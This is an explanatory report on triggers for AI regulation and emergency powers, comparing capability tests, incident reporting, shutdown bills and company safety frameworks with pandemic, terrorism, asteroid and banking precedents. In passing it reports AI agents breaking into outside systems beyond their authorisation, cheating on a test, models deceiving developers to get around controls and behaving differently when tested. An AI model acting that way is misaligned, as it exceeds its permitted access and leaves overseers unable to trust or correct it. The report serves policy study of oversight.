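A test of what a model can do comes closer to the danger than a count of calculations does. In December 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, drew up a list of abilities that should oblige a developer to add strong safeguards. He calls them tripwires. He is married to the president of Anthropic, and he presented the list as a starting point for argument. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) contains six:

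- advising a non-expert so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping several moderately resourced states to develop such weapons at least as well as a team of top experts could in 2023
- raising a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services
- dramatically speeding up the discovery of valuable, unknown software flaws
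- making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper, measured for example by the cost of changing one vote
- doing the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress compared with 2022–2024

To qualify as a tripwire, an ability had to be plausibly dangerous, testable and perhaps not far off. Karnofsky also looked for a "nontrivial" chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion, roughly what the NotPetya cyberattack cost in 2017. He thinks the case is weaker for the two hacking tripwires than for some of the others, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws.

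He also left out dangers that are easy to guard against. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, a developer should adopt it as soon as the danger seems somewhat plausible, without waiting for a trigger. Triggers are for safeguards that are expensive or slow to build, such as protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service. A company has to start work on those long before the trigger is met, or they won't be ready in time.

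Most of the tests that companies used in 2024 were much easier than the dangerous tasks they stood in for. A model that can't answer written questions about pathogens certainly can't guide someone through making one, so a low score is reassuring. But answering questions is far easier than helping someone make a weapon, so these tests become nearly useless once models pass them.

Karnofsky proposes to prepare for that moment by describing a "limit eval" for each tripwire, the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For biological weapons, researchers would recruit capable people without special training and give some of them the AI model and others only search engines and textbooks. Both groups would attempt laboratory tasks as hard as making a real weapon, but with a harmless substitute. He cites as a precedent the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American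 weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear bomb without access to classified information. Testers could then look for cheaper tests that any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass.

If a model passes the limit eval too, no practical way remains to show that it is safe, and Karnofsky proposes that the developer treat the model as having crossed the tripwire. This will cause some false alarms, because success in a laboratory does not always carry over to the world. Time is the harder problem, because a trial with human volunteers can take months and frontier models change every few months. A developer may have to choose between holding a model back and releasing it before the result arrives.

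Tests are likely to miss dangerous capabilities when testers don't find out everything a model can do. A company's test team may spend days looking for the right way to use a model, while a determined attacker may spend weeks. The problem is worse with models that can tell a test from real use. A developer that wants a low score can also get one without lying, by choosing easy tests or putting less effort into the testing.

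Vague wording also leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in July 2026, but whether this shows that a model has crossed Karnofsky's tripwire depends on how much faster counts as "dramatically" faster. He offers figures only as examples that each government or company could adjust, so there is no threshold until someone settles on a figure.

The triggers in his list go out of date more slowly because he uses dated baselines. He compares weapons help with what experts could do in 2023 and AI progress with the pace of 2022–2024. If a trigger instead compared each new model with whatever was already available, a series of small steps could greatly increase the total danger without ever setting it off.

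Legislators have begun to use capability as a trigger, mostly for mild requirements. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 25 June 2026 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Requiring a report is sensible when the test is uncertain, because a false positive does little harm.

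### Reported incidents

An incident trigger fires after something has gone wrong, so it is more convincing than a test but comes later. Early incidents give warning of a danger that would build up through small accidents, but when the danger is a single event, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, the first incident may be the catastrophe.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California's list covers death or injury caused by theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.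 A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts too, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the deception clause of California's law might apply. A company lawyer could argue that agents cheating on a test did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal looks even less like a critical incident. The events that did most to change opinion about loss of control in 2026 may therefore have fallen below the reporting threshold of a law written to detect them.

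Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because it makes companies disclose information that later laws can use. They also think California needs to ensure that government hears enough about serious incidents. The simplest improvement is to include near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The updated FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released in November 2026, does this. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026) explains that the bill would widen reporting to cover deception by models and incidents affecting critical infrastructure.

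More near-miss reports mean more false alarms, and an office with few staff could overlook the serious ones among hundreds of trivial ones. Each report takes little work, though, so the problem is mostly one of staffing. Bureau of AI, which publishes advice on managing AI risk, adds that the bill would attach civil penalties to near misses. A penalty for failing to report a near miss helps, but fining a company for the near miss itself gives it a reason not to search its records, and such searches uncovered most of the known cases.

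A company can also fail to report an incident because it doesn't know about it. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach almost eight weeks after it happened, so a 15-day deadline that runs from discovery would have expired more than two months after the event. A law could require companies to log what their agents do and review the logs within a set time, so that they discover incidents sooner.

Incident definitions go out of date more slowly than the other triggers, because death, theft and deception mean the same whatever the technology. They still need revision when a new, unlisted kind of accident occurs, as happened in July.

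### An official's judgment of danger

The remaining option is to give a named official the power to decide that a model is dangerous and stop it. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, members of both parties introduced a "kill switch" bill in the House. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, said it was needed to prevent catastrophic harm. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block unsafe models, a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

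An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), would have required that, before training a large model, developers be able to shut it down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost. On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations that would go further by letting the state itself order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also require independent testing throughout training and use, and let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) names the outside advisers, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political theorist Rob Reich. The governor-elect,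 Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (*Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, Newsroom America, 2026).

A day later, two Democrats and a Republican in the House outlined the SAFE AI Act. It would include emergency authority to stop models that pose what sponsor Sara Jacobs called "a serious and immediate danger", and leave states free to adopt stronger rules (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors published draft text on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares this draft with Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

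The three bills differ in what the government would know before it acted. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. The other two bills rely on independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act requires a licence before any advanced model's release. A licence reverses the usual arrangement by making the company wait until an official is satisfied, so a false alarm would normally delay the release.

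No legislature had passed any of these proposals by early December 2026.

#### What would count as "serious and immediate"?

Bureau of AI observes that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are standards of judgment, and that the summaries of the proposals don't specify what evidence would meet them. Much therefore depends on the wording. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the test in the kill switch bill is whether a system is capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Several developers already say they can't rule out their models helping a novice make a biological weapon, so an official could find many current models capable of catastrophic harm. The power would then be available at any time, and its use would depend on who held the office.

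"Immediate" has the opposite fault, because it excludes almost everything until harm is close. In July 2026 it would have left an official very little time to act. The official could not have named a model to shut down until OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert, and soon afterwards there was little left to stop.

American mine safety law suggests a more usable meaning. It treats a danger as imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can remove it. An inspector therefore compares how fast the harm could arrive with how fast people can prevent it. For an AI model, officials would need to know three things:

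- what the model can do, from capability tests
- what it can reach, from records of its access to outside systems
- how long the developer needs to stop it, from drills

The time it takes to stop a model is the least familiar of these measures, and a government can measure it in advance. If a developer needs five days to find and halt its agents, unauthorised access by a strong hacking model is an immediate danger. If it needs ten minutes, the same access may only need an incident report. California's proposal that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models would produce this evidence if someone runs the drills. By this test, the July incident was an immediate danger because the agents had days to act. It probably wasn't serious enough, given how little the agents obtained, although nobody could have known that at the time.

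Officials may still wait too long to shut down a model because they fear blame if this cuts off hospitals and businesses that depend on it, or act too soon because they dislike the company. Bureau of AI recommends that organisations write down in advance which observable events, such as a model acting outside its test environment, lead to which decision, and name the person who decides. Governments could do the same, and could make every order lapse after a fixed number of days unless a court or an independent panel confirms it.

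Judgment doesn't go out of date, because an official can respond to things that no statute foresaw, such as the agents' message board. But judgment needs information. Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue halting orders almost at once, while most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary might have the power to stop a model but few of the tests that would justify using it. Having the power early is still better than lacking it in an emergency, but the incident reports and evaluators should come first or at the same time, because they are less of a burden if the danger never arrives.

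The draft contains another kind of trigger. CAISI could require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into developing them, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The trigger corresponds to Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research, but regulators could act on the speed of progress before any particular model looked dangerous. That speed is hard to measure, since developers could show slow progress on the tests regulators use and make fast progress elsewhere.

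### Laws that wait for the impact

The triggers described so far are meant to take effect before harm occurs. In the Financial Times' *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, a law professor at Penn State proposes triggers that respond to AI's effects instead. Legislatures would pass "adaptive" laws now that take effect automatically when official statistics reach certain benchmarks. If job losses mounted, the laws would provide extra unemployment benefits and raise taxes on the rich. If employment grew, they might improve sick leave and reduce company subsidies. American states already have trigger laws on abortion, Medicaid and rent control, and courts could settle disputes about whether a benchmark had been reached.

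The proposal has advantages over the compute threshold. Government statistics on income or employment are hard for any single company to manipulate. Benefits and taxes could also rise on a sliding scale, so that a small error in measurement would cause only a small error in the response. A single threshold imposes every duty at once on a company that crosses it, which gives companies on either side a reason to dispute the measurement. Agreement may also be easier to reach, because people who expect mass unemployment and people who expect a boom can vote for the same law, each group believing that the provisions for the other outcome will never apply.

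Statistics don't record why people lost their jobs. If the purpose of a rule is to support the unemployed, the cause hardly matters, and a benefit that starts in an ordinary recession still largely serves its purpose. If the purpose is to tax or restrict AI companies, the courts would have to decide whether AI caused the job losses, a question that economists argue about for years.

Adaptive laws also suit only harms that arrive gradually and that a government can still repair. The Penn State professor mentions a study in which cancer doctors became 20% worse at spotting precancerous growths on their own after relying on AI. A health ministry could set a benchmark for this decline and respond with more training. A benchmark for deaths from an engineered pandemic would not be useful, because the government could not repair the harm once the benchmark was reached.

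The EU considered another trigger, which was whether people were ready to comply with the rule. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the digital omnibus. The duties would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and no later than December 2027. For AI in products such as machinery, they would begin twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than August 2028.

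The European Parliament and the member states' governments rejected this mechanism in 2026 and kept the two final dates as fixed starting dates. Companies could then plan for a known day instead of waiting for the Commission's confirmation. Companies also sit on the committees that write the standards, so under the rejected mechanism they could have delayed their own duties by working slowly. But the fixed dates will arrive whether or not the standards are finished, and the EU has already had to postpone once because they weren't.

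## How have triggers worked outside AI?

AI triggers are too new to have much of a record. Governments have used triggers for longer to prepare for pandemics, terrorist attacks, asteroids and banking crises. Some of those triggers are fixed formulas, some depend on an official's decision, and some combine the two.

### Pandemic insurance

In 2014 Ebola spread through West Africa faster than foreign governments could raise money to contain it. Two years later the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to have money ready for the next outbreak. Part of the facility was a cash fund controlled by a committee on which Australia, Germany and Japan held the votes. The rest was insurance worth up to $425 million, which the Bank obtained in 2017 by selling bonds to investors and signing contracts with insurance companies. Donors paid the premiums. If an outbreak met the conditions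 in a formula, the investors and insurers would lose money and the poorest affected countries would receive it.

The formula depended on the virus. For a coronavirus, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), an outbreak had to meet all of these conditions:

- at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the Bank
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
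- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- exponential growth in cases, as calculated by an independent modelling firm, AIR Worldwide

In August 2018 Ebola broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The outbreak lasted almost two years and killed more than 2,200 people. The insurance paid nothing because the Ebola formula also required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and only a handful of people died across the border in Uganda. The committee did pay $50 million from the cash fund in 2019, after paying $11.4 million for a smaller Congolese outbreak in 2018.

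The Bank had set up the facility because of Ebola, and had chosen the conditions from historical data. The West African epidemic killed thousands of people in three countries and would easily have met the border condition. The formula fitted that epidemic much better than this one, which stayed almost entirely in one country, although one could argue that the insurance was for international epidemics.

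COVID-19 did meet the formula's conditions, but slowly. The first reports from China came at the end of December 2019, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. The insurance news site Artemis reported that the pandemic had already far exceeded the case and death conditions when the 12 weeks ended on 23 March. Only the growth test remained, and AIR needed two weeks of data to calculate it. In mid-April, AIR announced that the outbreak had met the test. On 27 April, about 17 weeks after the first reports, the committee divided $195.84 million among 64 countries. They had received all the money by the end of September.

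The Center for Global Development, a think tank, contrasts this timetable with the facility's promise, in its brochure, of payment "within days of an outbreak". If cases double every week, they increase twelvefold in the 25 days between the end of the 12 weeks and AIR's announcement. The growth test presumably spared investors from paying for outbreaks that were already dying out, but the poorest countries suffered from the delay.

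The World Bank points out that when the pandemic met the last condition, those countries had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the world total. This suggests that the trigger fired before the worst of the pandemic there, though countries that can test few people also report few cases. The money came too late to help contain the virus, and the rules barred spending it on preparation. Countries next to an outbreak could not receive any money until they had cases themselves.

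Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, so the poorest countries received about $89 million more than the insurance cost. That doesn't show the insurance was a good purchase, because a pandemic happened to arrive within three years. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing* praises the modelling behind the facility but blames the growth test for much of the facility's slowness and complexity. The Bank let the insurance expire in July 2020 and closed the facility in April 2021.

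### A terrorism backstop that has never paid

Before September 2001, American businesses' ordinary insurance usually covered terrorism at no separate charge. *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (Webel, 2013), an analysis for Congress, reports that this cover then became very expensive, if insurers offered it at all. Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026) reports that construction projects stalled because lenders wouldn't finance buildings without it.

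The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing the losses from a large attack. The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism. To be certified, according to Insurance Journal (2015), an attack must endanger life and property, aim to influence the public or government policy, and cause more than $5 million of losses. Losses across the industry must also exceed a much higher threshold, now $200 million, before the government pays anything.

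No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an attack as an act of terrorism. In April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured hundreds. Seventeen months later, a Treasury spokesperson still said the Secretary "has not determined" whether the bombing was an act of terrorism under the law (Insurance Journal, 2014). Ten years after the bombing, Claims Journal (2023) could not establish whether it went uncertified because the losses were too small or because the evidence of the bombers' intent was too weak.

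Treasury's silence created uncertainty about insurance cover, even though the bombing was far too small for a federal payment. Many policies without terrorism cover exclude certified acts, so certification could have left those businesses without compensation. Policies with terrorism cover often pay only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the act, so without a decision those businesses couldn't be sure of compensation either. In 2020 Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that Treasury had never told the industry whether it was reviewing the bombing. Most insurers GAO interviewed feared that the same silence after another attack would leave them unsure whether to pay claims, and at risk of breaking state law.

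The backstop may still have affected the market, because an insurer decides whether to offer cover before an attack. Suppose an insurer collects $500 million a year in the relevant premiums and faces $1 billion in claims from a certified attack. It pays the first $100 million, which is 20% of its premiums, and then 20% of the remaining $900 million. Its loss is $280 million instead of $1 billion. An insurer that knows this in advance can set a price for the cover, and a developer who buys it can get a loan.

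It's harder to say how much of the market's recovery the law caused. Insurers often withdraw after a disaster and return once they have raised prices, and Congress acted only 14 months after the attacks, so some of the recovery may have happened without the law. Insurers also have an interest in praising the law, because the government doesn't charge them upfront for its promise. The attack that Congress feared, another on the scale of 2001, has not happened and the trigger has not fired, but the promise has probably made cover cheaper and easier to buy.

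The law expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373–15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and its bill would raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million starting in 2029, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). APPA, which represents publicly owned electricity companies, says the House also loosened the bill's timetable for certifying an event, at Treasury's request. The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 without opposition on 28 September. Congress still has to reconcile the two versions, as Hemenway explains in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026). The House scheduled a terrorism insurance bill for 8 December, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026).

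### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres across, two days after its closest approach to Earth. It had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032, with enough force to devastate a city. Only one other asteroid in 25 years, Apophis in 2004, had reached the same level on astronomers' hazard scale.

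Two international groups with United Nations backing handle asteroid threats. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) must issue a warning when an object more than 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of impact. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group considers ways to deflect an asteroid. It advises starting to plan when the chance of impact is above 1%, the object is larger than 50 metres and the impact is less than 50 years away.

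*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs what happened from 900 emails and interviews with 36 specialists. The estimated chance of impact passed the 1% trigger on 27 January 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sent its first warning outside an exercise. The warning put the chance of impact at 1.3% and the chance of a safe pass at almost 99%. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, fell below 1% two days later and stood at 0.004% on 24 February, when IAWN told the same recipients that the danger was over. The trigger had fired for an impact that wasn't coming, and astronomers found this out almost eight years before the possible impact date.

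The chance of impact rose to 3.1% because astronomers had narrowed the range of places the asteroid might pass through in 2032, not because it had moved closer to Earth's path. In a simplified picture, the range is a line a million kilometres long, and Earth, which is nearly 13,000 kilometres wide, covers 1.3% of it. More observations shorten the line. If Earth is still on the line when it is 420,000 kilometres long, Earth covers 3.1% of it. Further observations then usually rule out the part of the line that includes Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing. The European Space Agency's (ESA) *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* describes this pattern as common.

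The planning group handled its own threshold differently. The asteroid met all three conditions, but on 5 February the group decided it was too early to recommend a mission and put off the decision until late April or May, when the asteroid would fade from view. Waiting did little harm, because new observations were arriving every few days and any impact was years away. It would have done more harm if the asteroid had faded from view with the chance of impact still at 10%. Brent Barbee, a NASA engineer who studied possible missions, advised further work on spacecraft that could launch quickly in such a case.

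Better equipment could have prevented most of the alarm. With the Arecibo radar telescope in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, astronomers could have learned as much about the orbit within a week of the discovery as they learned in months with other telescopes.

Journalists kept asking why the impact probability changed. ESA advised its partners to give the known facts, avoid speculation and mention the 99% chance of a miss. NASA said little at first because it feared dramatising a risk that would probably disappear, and it asked other organisations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might land. A newspaper nevertheless redrew an amateur's map so that the danger zone crossed several extra countries, and some smaller papers copied it. Borzych found that most of the well over 100 news reports were accurate, and he judged the episode a public relations success. He was working in the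 NASA office he was reviewing, but he also recorded its mistakes, including late alerts to astronomers who could have measured the asteroid while it was bright.

### A buffer for banks

Banks fund their loans partly with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. In a recession, losses use up capital, and banks may cut lending to stay above the legal minimum, which makes the recession worse. To counter this, regulators agreed after the 2008 financial crisis on the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that banks build up in good times and that the regulator can release in bad ones. At a rate of 1%, a bank with £100 billion of British loans, adjusted for risk, must hold an extra £1 billion of capital.

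The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had set the countercyclical capital buffer rate at 1% and planned to raise it to 2% by December 2020. On 9 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the committee cut the rate to zero with immediate effect, according to the Bank's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2020). The committee acted in time, and the Bank estimated that the cut would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, 13 times their net borrowing from banks in 2019.

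It is less clear how much the release helped. The £190 billion was an upper limit on extra lending, not a measure of how much more banks lent, and the Bank cut interest rates and offered banks cheap funding in the same week. The committee had also released the buffer after the June 2016 vote to leave the European Union, as London South East reported. No banking crisis followed that vote, and the committee later raised the buffer rate. By March 2026 it stood at 2%, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

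The US Federal Reserve has had the power to set a countercyclical capital buffer for banks for about a decade but has kept the rate at zero throughout, so it had no buffer to release when the pandemic arrived. In March 2019 the governor Lael Brainard was the only board member to vote against keeping the rate at zero, according to Reg Report's *Fed Board votes to keep countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) at 0%* (2019).

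The two central banks disagreed about when to start raising the buffer. The Fed's policy is to raise it when there is "an elevated risk of above-normal future losses", so the rate is zero in ordinary times. The British committee wants a rate of around 2% in ordinary times, because it doesn't expect to see every crisis coming. In 2020 the shock was a virus, which gave no sign in the credit markets, so a regulator waiting for dangerous lending would have waited too long. Defenders of the American choice point out that large American banks already hold substantial capital under other rules, and those banks did keep lending in 2020. The lack of a buffer was therefore a missed opportunity, but it hasn't been shown to have caused harm.

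### Formulas and officials

| Case | Who or what decided | Did the event come? | Did the trigger fire? | Was the response in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in Congo, insurance | Formula | Yes | No | No payment |
| COVID-19, insurance | Formula | Yes | Yes, after 15 weeks | Too late for containment |
| Terrorism backstop | Treasury Secretary, within a formula | Not on the scale of 2001 | No | Not needed so far |
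| 2024 YR4, warning | Formula | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 YR4, mission planning | Committee, guided by a formula | No | Conditions met, committee waited | Not needed |
| British bank buffer | Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American bank buffer | Central bank board | Yes | Never raised | Nothing to release |

Investors would have been unlikely to buy pandemic bonds if a committee of donors could take their money at will, so the World Bank needed a formula for when to pay out. But each added condition made the formula more likely to miss a real pandemic. If each of the six conditions held in time in 90% of real pandemics, independently of the others, all six would hold in only 53%. That is below the 69% that the standby rule in the worked example needed to beat early preparation. The real conditions overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but any AI law that requires a model to meet several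 conditions at once has the same problem.

Letting officials act when a trigger hasn't been met reduces this problem. The cash fund let the committee help Congo when the insurance couldn't, although with far less money than the insurance could have paid. The European Commission can similarly designate an AI model that falls below the computing threshold.

Officials can see what a formula leaves out, but they can also put off a decision indefinitely, as Treasury did after the Boston Marathon bombing. A formula gives a definite answer even when it fails, but nobody knew whether Treasury had reached a decision. Risk managers later asked for a deadline for certification decisions, and a deadline would also suit the emergency powers that Congress is considering for AI. If an AI agent broke into an outside system, for example, the responsible official could have ten days to publish a decision,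 with reasons, on whether the emergency power applied. The official could still decide to do nothing.

Britain's success with its countercyclical capital buffer supports official discretion less than it seems to. Releasing the buffer eased a requirement on banks, so they had no reason to resist, whereas an order to halt an AI model would impose a large cost on a company in the middle of an emergency. The harder decision in banking is to raise the buffer in good times, when banks object and the benefit is invisible, and the Fed has never done it.

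An AI law on the British pattern would require strong safeguards in ordinary times and let officials relax them when the evidence was reassuring. Officials would not have to recognise the danger in time, but companies would pay for the safeguards even if it never came. This pattern suits precautions that are cheap compared with the possible loss. For expensive measures, the handling of the asteroid 2024 YR4 is a better model. A formula triggered the warnings and extra observations, which cost little, while a committee decided when to begin work on a mission.

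### Publishing a number that keeps changing

The 1% rule for asteroids produces false alarms by design. If astronomers' estimates are accurate, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that just reach the threshold will miss. The estimated chance of impact also often rises after the warning, even for asteroids that will miss. Among 1,000 asteroids that each have a 1.3% chance of impact, about 13 will hit, and the estimates for all 13 must pass through 3.1% on the way to certainty. If the estimates move in small steps, only about 3.1% of the asteroids that reach 3.1% will hit. About 420 of the 1,000 will therefore reach 3.1%, and roughly 407 of those will miss.

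The specialists knew that the asteroid's estimated chance of impact could rise before it fell, and they planned for it. In January, Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's centre for calculating asteroid orbits, said it might reach 4 or 5% before, he hoped, dropping to zero. Three centres calculated the chance independently from shared observations. Their peak figures were 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%, close enough for the public to see that nobody had made up the number. Agencies that publish a changing probability can prepare people by saying in advance how it is likely to move and when they expect to know more.

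Estimates of AI catastrophe don't meet these conditions. The sceptical and worried groups in the study that Lohn cites gave estimates that differed 250-fold, and no new observations will bring them together within weeks. An agency that published a monthly probability of AI disaster would mostly be reporting changes of opinion. It could instead publish measurements, such as a model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities, the number of unauthorised intrusions by agents, and the time a developer needs to stop them, each beside the level that would trigger a response.

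Publishing the chance of an asteroid impact doesn't change the asteroid's path, but publishing that an AI model is close to being able to help someone make a weapon could attract people who want one. It could also push a developer towards easier tests. The agency could instead give the details to officials and outside evaluators and publish only whether the model has crossed the threshold, though the public would then get less warning beforehand.

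## Did AI companies keep their if-then commitments?

AI companies set triggers for themselves before most legislatures did. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed three months later. Between May 2025 and November 2026, both companies had to decide whether their models met the conditions in these frameworks and, if so, what to do.

### A promise to stop

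Holden Karnofsky, who later drew up the list of tripwires, described the general form of these promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. The essential addition is that if the safeguards aren't ready when a model gains the dangerous ability, the developer delays release or further development until they are.

His main example is a model that could talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could offer such a model only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It would also have to store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even keep a copy.

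Like the adaptive laws that respond to job losses, if-then commitments can appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Karnofsky notes that anyone who thinks dangerous models will never come can expect a commitment to require little beyond some testing. Managers can also estimate when a model will gain the dangerous ability, so the commitment gives them a deadline for hiring security staff. These benefits depend on the threat of delay, because a company that can miss the deadline without consequence has less reason to meet it.

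Companies differed in how firmly their early frameworks committed them to a delay. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 was the basic set, ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, and the higher levels were largely undefined. Anthropic promised to pause training and release if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

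OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated each model low, medium, high or critical on several kinds of risk, after accounting for its safeguards. OpenAI could release only models rated medium or below, and could continue developing only those rated high or below. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", which left it free to continue work.

Anthropic's promise also had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. Under the 2023 policy, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards an imminent catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in which case Anthropic would also press the US government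 to regulate. This exception was in a footnote, while the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI added its own exception for less careful rivals in April 2025.

### May 2025: acting without proof

Anthropic was the first to reach one of its own thresholds. On 22 May 2025 it released the model Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because its tests could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, although they had not established that it could. Anthropic tightened security for the model's weights and added classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

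Anthropic (2026) later counted this as a success, saying that the policy had given staff a reason to develop better classifiers and that the cost to the company was reasonable.

Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had made the ASL-3 standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 of the policy removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic reasoned that a weapons catastrophe was more likely to start with a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's restrictions, than with theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. That is plausible, but when a company relaxes a standard shortly before it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is correcting the standard or just making it easier to meet.

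Anthropic had loosened other promises before that. In October 2024 it extended the time between full assessments from three months to six and replaced fixed tests with a general duty to argue that its models were far enough from the thresholds. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It gave a reason each time, for example that the three-month schedule had pushed teams into running frequent tests when they could have been designing better ones.

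In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any framework specified the capability level at which the company would pause development.

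The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since few industries wrote down precise limits on acceptable risk in their first two or three years. The scores also measure what companies wrote, and a company can write an excellent framework and then ignore or replace it.

### February 2026: the pause disappears

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework with version 3.0, which no longer implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping the ASL-3 safeguards, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, which had been one of Anthropic's own commitments.

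One of the three reasons Anthropic gave in its announcement was that the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so those tests were no longer informative. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

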